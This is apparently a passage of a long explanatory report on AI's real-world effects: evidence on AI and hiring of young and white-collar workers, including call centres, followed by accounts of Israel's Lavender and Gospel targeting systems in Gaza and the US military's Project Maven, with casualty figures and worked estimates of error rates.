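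The researchers could not see which workplaces used AI, so they estimated each workplace's exposure, meaning the share of its work that AI could do, from the occupations it employed in 2010–12. More exposed workplaces later advertised more jobs for AI specialists but fewer jobs overall. Hiring fell most between 2014 and 2018, when AI recruitment was rising rapidly.

AI does not have to reduce hiring, because a firm that cuts its costs can lower its prices and sell more. In the researchers' model, the proportional change in a workplace's non-AI employment is

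exposure × [−1 + (*ερ* − 1)*π*],

where *ε* is how strongly sales respond to price, *ρ* is how much of a cost saving reaches customers, and *π* is the proportion saved on each task that AI takes over. The −1 stands for the displaced workers and the other term for the extra hiring. Suppose AI can do 10% of the work at a saving of 30%, the firm passes on the whole saving (*ρ* = 1), and *ε* is 2. Employment then falls by 7%. For employment to grow, *ε* would have to be above 4.3, which few businesses can expect.

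The fall in hiring appeared in every test with one measure of exposure to AI and in most tests with a second, but not with a third. The researchers found no effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. An earlier version of the paper, *AI and Jobs* (2020), reported that AI was not yet having "detectable aggregate labor market consequences". Workers whom one employer didn't hire may have found jobs with another.

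### The missing white-collar jobs

America has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). That shortfall is the largest recent figure, and comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

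A little under half of the 1.5 million is the fall in white-collar employment since April 2023. The rest is growth that the old trend predicted but that didn't happen, so the figure is not a count of people who lost their jobs, and it depends heavily on the trend. If white-collar employment would have grown a quarter of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, for instance because the workforce was ageing, the gap would be nearly 600,000 smaller.

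Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed, according to the report. Its evidence about AI in particular is more modest. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

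Payroll records allow a closer look because they include each worker's age and job title. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

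Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025.

The 19% somewhat overstates the number of jobs lost, because a graduate who takes a less exposed job instead of becoming a programmer lowers employment in the more exposed group and raises it in the less exposed one. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

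The best sign that AI is involved comes from data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users tend to have Claude do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. However, base pay in exposed occupations has not fallen behind, although one might expect weaker demand for workers to hold it down.

Government records show a similar pattern. *You’re (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses administrative data that link workers to employers. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, counted separately for each state, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Their employment stayed stable in less exposed industries. This result doesn't depend on which firms use ADP. But the paper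 measures exposure by industry, so it cannot show whether hiring fell in the jobs that AI can do.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the Federal Reserve's sharp interest rate rises, which began in March 2022, explain the fall in hiring better than AI does. Vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and dropped for the rest of the year. Nearly half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Even at the end of that year, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months. Both economists work for Google, which has an interest in the answer, but the early peak in vacancies is hard to explain by AI alone.

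They also show how an ordinary hiring freeze can look like young workers being replaced. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age, and employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year.

| Age group | Workers at the start | Workers a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 400 | 300 |
| 26–30 | 500 | 500 |
| 31–34 | 400 | 400 |

A general hiring freeze lasting one year would shrink the 22-to-25 age group by a quarter, because its 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would arrive. Every older group would gain as many people from the group below as it lost. The lack of a gap among experienced workers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks against explanations other than AI. In exposed occupations, vacancies for junior and senior staff also fell roughly in parallel, which fits a general freeze.

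Ageing alone cannot explain why hiring fell further in occupations more exposed to AI, but interest rates may help explain it. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

In reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared occupations' exposure to AI with estimates of how strongly their employment reacts to interest rates in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They found that exposed occupations were less sensitive on average. Construction, for example, reacts strongly to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. Both sides rely on the same 2020 study by Gregor Zens and colleagues, whose estimates are not very detailed by occupation and don't separate young workers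 from old. Tucker also found that exposed industries were not unusually sensitive to interest rates, but that rate shocks might still explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment.

In a stricter test, the Stanford researchers compared exposed and less exposed young workers in the same firm at the same time, so that a firm-wide freeze could not produce the difference. In this test the decline became significant only in 2024, and they accepted that other causes were at least partly behind the earlier fall. A start in 2024 is easier to reconcile with AI, because by then employers had had time to reorganise work around it. It also makes the immediate drop in Tucker's data look less like an effect of AI, unless employers stopped hiring in anticipation. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports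 that the results of the stricter test still point the same way but have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up.

Over-hiring during the pandemic is a weaker explanation for the gap among young workers. The gap remains without technology firms, which were the best-known over-hirers, and without computer occupations. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later fall was more than a correction. But some of the trends began to diverge before ChatGPT's release. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and it shrinks after controlling for education. The latter is hard to interpret, since AI may be reducing graduate employment because it is good at what universities teach.

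Offshoring is harder to rule out, because a job that can be done from home can often be done abroad for lower pay. The gap in the payroll data remains after controlling for remote work. However, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) reports some evidence that graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026 was linked to how much remote work an occupation allows.

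The general state of the economy also affects who finds work. According to the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle*, American employers are hiring little but also laying off few people. This protects people who already have jobs and leaves new entrants to bear most of the slowdown, with or without AI.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Fairlie and Wu found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026. They used the monthly government survey of households and compared June, July and August with the same months of earlier years, because graduates' unemployment always rises after they leave college. Recent graduates' unemployment had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. The survey covers far fewer young workers than ADP's records do, so it could have missed a moderate rise.

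Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution looked for a shift in the mix of occupations, because the jobs AI can do would make up a shrinking share of employment if it were replacing workers on a large scale. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In June 2026 the Budget Lab still found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

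A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard provides more direct evidence because it has data on which workplaces adopted AI. As Iscenko and Curto Millet summarise it, adoption had no effect on earnings, hours or the number of jobs. Young workers' employment did fall in Denmark, but the researchers concluded that AI was not the reason. Work by Johnston and Makridis, cited in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), links exposure to AI to rising employment across American industries up to 2024.

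Most of these results are compatible with the payroll study. Young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so their employment could fall sharply without noticeably changing the national totals. And a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop still counts as employed.

The data rule out mass displacement in the United States up to the summer of 2026. They support the much narrower claim that AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some exposed occupations since about 2024. Nobody has shown how large that effect is, and the Stanford researchers call their 19% gap descriptive, not an estimate of what AI caused. Attributing all of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs to AI goes well beyond the evidence.

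### Call centres and the Philippines

Call centres should be among the first places to lose jobs, because chatbots answer routine questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the industry's worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009.

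The workforce data firm also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two grew together until ChatGPT's release. Call centres then stalled or shrank, while other office work kept growing. A recession or a rise in interest rates would probably have hurt both. Offshoring is also a poor explanation for a fall in the worldwide total, since it mainly moves jobs between countries. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of chatbots from that of other ways to avoid phone calls, such as better websites and apps.

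By contrast, the industry association in the Philippines, one of the world's main locations for this work, says that contact centres and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who thinks AI is "fueling" the industry's expansion.

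The Philippine and worldwide figures can both be right. The Philippine total includes back-office services as well as call centres, and companies in rich countries may automate some of their calls and send the rest to the Philippines. The growth refutes predictions that AI would quickly eliminate the industry, but hiring might have been stronger without AI. In a 2025 study, AI assistance helped customer support staff resolve 15% more issues an hour. At that rate, an employer with a fixed number of issues needs 13% fewer people, so the work has to grow by 15% to keep everyone employed.

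The association has also cut its 2028 employment target for the wider outsourcing industry from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. The cut may not be due to AI, because the old target was probably too ambitious anyway. It required growth of about 9.6% a year, as the economist JC Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times, but the industry grew by 3.7% in 2025. American proposals to bring call centres home could also reduce hiring.

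In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, about half of the call centre workers who leave go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher.

### Jobs that were never offered

A job that an employer decides not to offer leaves almost no trace, unlike a layoff, which happens to a particular person on a particular day and often leads to severance pay and a claim for unemployment benefit. Suppose a firm that used to hire ten graduates a year now hires six, and 300 apply. Four of the 294 people it turned down would have had a job, but nobody can say which four. The applicants also cannot know whether AI took over the work those four would have done.

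This makes the harm hard to document even if it is large. Australia could repay the victims of Robodebt because each false debt was recorded with a name and an amount, but no such record exists for the 1.5 million missing jobs.

AI's effect on jobs is also hard to detect in official statistics. New graduates usually haven't worked long enough to claim unemployment benefit, so they don't appear in the claims data. Equitable Growth, an American research group, adds that claims and unemployment rates respond to natural disasters, economic disruptions and the seasons, which makes an effect of AI hard to isolate. The Census Bureau's linked records of workers and employers are better suited to the task but arrive four to six months late.

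People without work generally count as unemployed only if they have looked for a job in the past four weeks. To include those who had given up or not yet started looking, Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't searching. This wider unemployment rate for graduates was nearly two percentage points higher, but it didn't rise significantly in the summer of 2026 either.

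Since nobody can identify the people who missed out, any remedy has to cover whole groups. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three presidents, wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, instead of relying on cash payments. Punongbayan recommends paid apprenticeships, because recruits have traditionally learned on the simple tasks that AI now does. Without apprenticeships, an industry could run short of experienced workers years after it stopped hiring beginners. Individual employers have little reason to prevent this, because workers they pay to train can leave for a rival.

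## Israel's target-generating systems in Gaza

Gaza's health ministry has published the names of most of the dead there, but it is much harder to establish how far software contributed to their deaths. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) keep the records of individual strikes secret, so most of what outsiders know comes from officers who spoke anonymously.

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by the Palestinian group Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israel responded by bombing Gaza on a scale it had never attempted. Three of the tools it used became notorious. Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings to strike, and "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a suspect came home. Unlike drones that choose their own targets, all three are decision-support systems, because a human had to approve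 each strike.

Most of the evidence comes from three investigations. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), produced with the Hebrew news site Local Call, drew on accounts from six intelligence officers who had used such systems during the war. For *The New York Times*'s *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a team interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records. *The Washington Post* spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Some officers may have talked to more than one outlet, so the accounts may overlap.

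### From phone records to a bombed house

The reported steps for a junior militant were roughly these:

1. **Collecting data.** Israel controls Gaza's telephone networks and can tap and track phones. It combines this with social media, photographs and other intelligence.
2. **Scoring.** Lavender used machine learning to find traits that known militants shared, then gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100. Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target. This step has the best public evidence, since an officer described such a system in a 2023 lecture in Tel Aviv. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had also published a guide to building one. Among the traits he suggested were belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often.
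3. **Approval.** An officer checked the result, in some units very briefly. This rests on anonymous sources, and the IDF disputes it.
4. **Finding the person at home.** "Where's Daddy?" tracked phones and sent an alert. The account of how officers used it is anonymous, but the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the military has a tool that does this.
5. **Estimating who else was there.** Officers often used a simple model based on phone signals, according to 17 soldiers and officials who spoke to *The New York Times*.
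6. **Bombing the house.** Three of +972's sources said the air force used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save the expensive ones.

The Gospel is less secret because the military boasted about it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. A former military leader told The Washington Post that its image recognition could search years of satellite photographs for signs of a buried rocket launcher, cutting a week's work to half an hour.

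The resulting lists also included "power targets", such as tower blocks and public buildings, according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. Intelligence sources told the magazine that the army bombed these mainly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. By the military's count, they made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days of the war. The military says all of them had a legitimate military purpose. People had created the category years before the war, though software may have helped to find the buildings.

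### Twenty seconds per target

According to +972's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90% of these people were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name.

One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, dealt with dozens a day, and called himself a "stamp of approval". He listened to make sure the person was a man, since the armed groups have no female fighters. This check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother. B. said this was a common source of error.

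Other accounts describe less uniform vetting. *The Washington Post* reported that it took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. The newspaper's sources also said that the army had cut the number of human sources needed to confirm one of Lavender's predictions from two to one. Some soldiers skipped confirmation altogether. At least eight officers told *The New York Times* that the amount of checking varied between units. Some units required an officer to overhear a man talking about his role in Hamas's military wing, while three officers said that others required only that Lavender had listed him.

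Lavender reportedly marked up to 37,000 names. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve them all in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At five hours each, checking them would take 185,000 hours. The targeting centre's 300 or so soldiers could have done that in roughly two months if they worked ten hours a day and did nothing else. They could therefore have checked the names carefully, but not as fast as the commanders wanted.

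An officer who defended the short checks told +972 that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant. Human Rights Watch rejects this reasoning in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), arguing that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot then cite lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. This objection is weaker for the first days of the war, when Israel was still fighting Hamas inside its own territory and feared an invasion from Lebanon, though a junior militant asleep at home was seldom an urgent threat.

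B. also defended Lavender by saying that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Angry people do make bad judgements, but nobody has published an error rate for the officers who chose targets without Lavender, so there is no human baseline for the 10% error rate. The only comparison on record is for a different tool, a language-processing system that an internal audit found to be less accurate than a human officer.

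### What a 10% error rate means

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and 10% of them were not militants, it wrongly marked 3,700 people, or about one in 600 of the civilians among Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The 10% is a share of the people marked, so unlike the false-flag rate of a benefits tool, it already accounts for most of the population being innocent.

The figure of 3,700 is uncertain. With a sample of 300, chance alone would give a plausible range of about 2,400 to 5,000. The 37,000 was also a peak, reached when officers set the threshold low. B. said they lowered it on days when they ran short of targets. People with lower scores look less like known militants, so a larger share of them are probably civilians. Suppose 20,000 people passed the original threshold with an error rate of 10%, and lowering it added 17,000 with an error rate of 30%. Then 7,100 of the 37,000 would be errors,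 almost twice the original figure of 3,700.

The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, which does not by itself make someone a lawful target, because Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the internal security ministry and civil defence workers. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker as correctly identified.

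Not everyone who was marked was struck. Sources told +972 that the army would accept the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. At 20 civilians for each of the 37,000 people on the list, 740,000 would have died, nearly a third of Gaza's population. The health ministry counted about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks, so the army cannot have struck most of the people on the list and killed anywhere near the permitted number of civilians each time. By its own count, the army hit 15,000 targets of all kinds in the first 35 days, including tunnels and tower blocks. One officer recalled that there were always another 36,000 names waiting, and another said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two to save bombs.

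No public source gives the number of marked people whom Israel attacked. If Israel attacked 5,000 of them and the error rate was 10%, about 500 attacks targeted the wrong person, and most of those 500 attacks probably also killed others in the house.

### The military's reply

The IDF (2024, last updated 19 October 2026) says it is "completely false" that the systems select targets autonomously. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that being listed there is never enough to make someone a target. It says the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research. The analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians in each case. The IDF also says that the tools make analysts more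 accurate.

Like the military, the 16 soldiers and officials who described Lavender to *The New York Times* called it a database, and they said it listed the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants. The officer who lectured in 2023, however, said of the system he described, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." Both descriptions may be accurate, since a database can store scores as well as addresses, but the military's leaves out the scoring, which matters most.

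Much of the military's reply concerns what the rules require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible and says they differ mainly on whether anyone properly vetted a name after the system first flagged it. The military told *The New York Times* that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. It could settle much of the dispute by publishing what the analyst saw and how long the review took, even for a small sample of strikes.

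### Guesses about people and buildings

Human Rights Watch doubts that the tools could work even if people used them carefully. It believes that Lavender, or a closely related system, uses "positive unlabeled learning". Developers give the program a set of people whom the military already suspects and a much larger set whom nobody has classified. The program then searches the second set for people who resemble those in the first. Because the developers have no confirmed civilians for comparison, it is hard to tell which traits mark a fighter and which are merely common among people who know one. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but a high score can reverse that presumption because of legal behaviour, such as changing phones or addresses, which people often do in wartime.

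The organisation also objects to the phone location data. A phone mast shows only roughly where a phone is, not who is holding it. In May 2024 the organisation's researchers found military data that the IDF had apparently published by mistake in the code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

Officers used the same 620 blocks to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. They compared current phone use in a block with use before the war, and assumed that the number of people in each building had fallen by the same proportion. If 40 people had lived in a building and phone use in the block was down by three-quarters, the estimate would be 10. One unit's software showed a green light when estimated occupancy was 25% or less, so this building would have qualified for a commander's decision. But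 phones also stop working when the electricity fails, young children don't have them, and displaced families crowd together. If 60 people were sheltering in the building, the estimate could still be 10, well within a limit of 20.

Kingsley reports that American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about this model from November 2023 onward. The Israeli military rarely counted the dead after a strike, so it had little chance of discovering the model's errors itself. The model's crude arithmetic may have done more harm than Lavender's machine learning, because it applied to strikes on real militants as well as on people the army had misidentified.

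Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used any of the tools. Its criticism therefore shows that the tools could cause wrongful deaths, but not that they caused any particular deaths. In a separate statement, Human Rights Watch (2024) said the military had not answered its detailed questions, and called for impartial investigations into whether the tools had contributed unlawfully to civilian deaths.

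### Rules or software?

David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against giving the software too much credit. "If things are going wrong, it's because human beings have the wrong rules," he told The National (2024).

The rules on risking civilian lives certainly changed first. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars the limit had often been zero, sometimes five and rarely ten or more. A second order the next day capped the number of civilians that strikes could endanger at 500 a day in total, and the leadership dropped that cap two days later.

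Israel's two attempts to kill Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in the militant group Islamic Jihad, show how much the military's rules for strikes mattered. In 2014 the military telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof before it bombed his house, and everyone escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning, and the bomb killed him and 20 members of his family. Israel had known who he was since at least 2014, so it did not need Lavender to identify him.

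An example with invented numbers helps to separate the causes. Suppose software lists 1,000 men, 10% of whom are not militants, and each strike on a home kills the listed man and five civilians.

| | Strikes | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| List with 10% errors, army bombs family homes | 1,000 | 5,100 |
| List without errors, army bombs family homes | 900 | 4,500 |
| List with 10% errors, army strikes only men who are alone | up to 1,000 | up to 100 |
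| Analysts find 200 militants by hand, army bombs family homes | 200 | 1,000 |

On these assumptions, a target list with no misidentifications would save 600 civilians, while a ban on bombing family homes would save at least 5,000. The misidentifications that dominate the debate about Lavender therefore account for about 12% of the civilian deaths. But the last row shows that software can also increase deaths by supplying more targets than people could have found. The number of deaths is the number of strikes multiplied by the average deaths per strike, so it makes little sense to assign one share to the rules and the rest to the software. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender investigation, likewise told Democracy Now! that the systems wiped out families when combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy.

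Israel's earlier wars in Gaza help to show whether the software really increased the number of strikes. +972 collected these figures, mostly from official statements:

| War | Days | Targets struck | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

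The military first used the new targeting systems in 2021, yet it struck fewer targets a day than in 2008 or 2012. The rate tripled only in 2023, after the rules had changed. Better software alone therefore did not produce more bombing. But intelligence sources said that in 2014 and 2021 the air force had run out of valuable targets within days or weeks. In 2023 it used up much of its vetted list within days and kept bombing. Two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that the Gospel made this possible. Most likely, the change in rules started the mass bombing of homes and the software helped to sustain it.

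The timing supports part of this. By the 14th day, hospitals and officials in Gaza had counted about 3,100 dead children, women and elderly men, and the blanket approval for Lavender came only around that time. But another officer said the mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came after two weeks. Until someone resolves this inconsistency, any estimate of how many deaths followed from Lavender's list is a guess.

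### Casualty data and suppliers

In August 2025 *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call published figures from an Israeli military intelligence database that listed 47,653 people the military considered active fighters. In May 2025 the database recorded about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead. The health ministry's toll was then about 53,000, so named fighters made up 17% of the dead. The true share is probably higher, because soldiers also kill fighters they cannot identify. The military said the figures were incorrect but did not say which ones. Earlier that year it had publicly estimated that about 20,000 fighters were dead, which would still mean that more than 60% of the dead were civilians. Neither figure measures Lavender's accuracy, because both cover every kind of attack, including ground combat.

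The death toll has kept rising. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* cites a UN count of at least 64,656 deaths, including more than 18,000 children.

The Associated Press found in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI models from the American companies Microsoft and OpenAI had risen nearly 200-fold between the week before the Hamas attack and March 2024. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described another of the agency's findings in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. A translation tool had misread an Arabic word meaning "payment" as one meaning "payload", which put people on a target list, though in that case someone noticed the mistake.

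Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of the military using its technology to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August *The Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200 was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and that intelligence officers had used it to prepare air strikes. The following month Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, though the unit had reportedly already moved the archive elsewhere. A supplier can therefore withdraw a tool that no court or regulator has examined.

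In June 2026, Human Rights Watch asked governments to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system until they have rules that guarantee informed human judgement. This would also cover American targeting software. The IDF says it intends to keep using such technology, for "military and humanitarian benefits".

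## American strikes with the Maven system

American forces began using image recognition to find targets in December 2017, more than three years before Israel first used its new targeting systems in a war. The programme, Project Maven, has since become the platform the US military used to plan its 2026 air campaign against Iran. Civilians have died in strikes that were, or may have been, planned with Maven's help, but the military rarely discloses what the software contributed.

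### Image recognition, a planning platform and a language model

Maven was created to address a shortage of analysts. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day's imagery. At that pace, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

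The first part of Maven is a set of machine learning models that search video and satellite images for vehicles, people and other objects. Google worked on the project at first but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines drone video, satellite images, radar and written intelligence on one screen. It can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend munitions. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes staff clicking and dragging to plan a strike in minutes, a task that once took hours or days. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 people used the system by September 2026.

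Palantir later connected the platform to Anthropic's language model Claude. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises documents for the people planning strikes. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, confirm that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven in the Iran campaign. Reports differ on its role there. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude did not draw up target lists. The two accounts might describe the same work, if Claude summarised the files and Maven turned them into a ranked list. By September the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic and was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models within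 weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Defense One (2026) notes that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target, so Maven is a decision-support system. But the human share of the work can be very small. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the intelligence agency in charge of Maven, said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". He also said a team of 20 people using it had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people reviewed 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time.

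Maven's image recognition has been compared with human performance, which is unusual for a military tool. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then. A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish between missing a rocket launcher, which leaves a threat in place, and mistaking a farm lorry for one, which may get the driver killed.

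### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia was one of the first places where the US military used Maven, and it is the only one with a published comparison of civilian harm before and after. American special forces there were helping to fight the Islamist group al-Shabaab. The comparison comes from *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the news site The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The third row below is calculated from the first two.

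| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so more strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths and deadlier strikes account for the other 19. The change in the last row, from roughly 9 of 64 strikes to roughly 31 of 153, could be due to chance. A gap that wide would appear about a quarter of the time even if the risk per strike had stayed the same.

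The biggest problem with blaming Maven is that the rules for strikes changed in the same year. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that the military could then attack anyone it deemed a member of al-Shabaab, whereas previously a target also had to threaten the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet each attack. Brigadier General Donald Bolduc, who then led American special operations in Africa, said that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and made more use of private contractors.

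The looser rules took effect nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" column already includes some of their effect. A monthly count would help separate the two effects, because software that arrived in December could not have caused a rise that began in the spring of 2017.

The president's policy explains the number of strikes much better than Maven does. Common Dreams reports 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone under Trump, 51 in Joe Biden's four years and 96 in less than a full year of Trump's second term. These totals seem to use a narrower definition than Airwars does. Maven was available throughout Biden's presidency, yet strikes fell to about 13 a year. If the software had been the main reason for the bombing, they should have stayed high. Maven may still have helped officers find enough targets once the policy allowed more strikes.

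Airwars' page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007, but the two columns above add up to 104 in only four years. The page covers declared or likely American strikes with reasonably good reporting, so the November comparison presumably includes weaker allegations.

In reply to the investigation, Palantir said its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somali figures don't support that either. More accurate targeting should have reduced the share of strikes that harmed civilians, but if anything the share went up. Looser rules could have hidden an improvement, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

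The military seems to have chosen Somalia partly because mistakes there would have few consequences for it. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Her book *Project Maven* reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage.

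### The vehicle at Barisha

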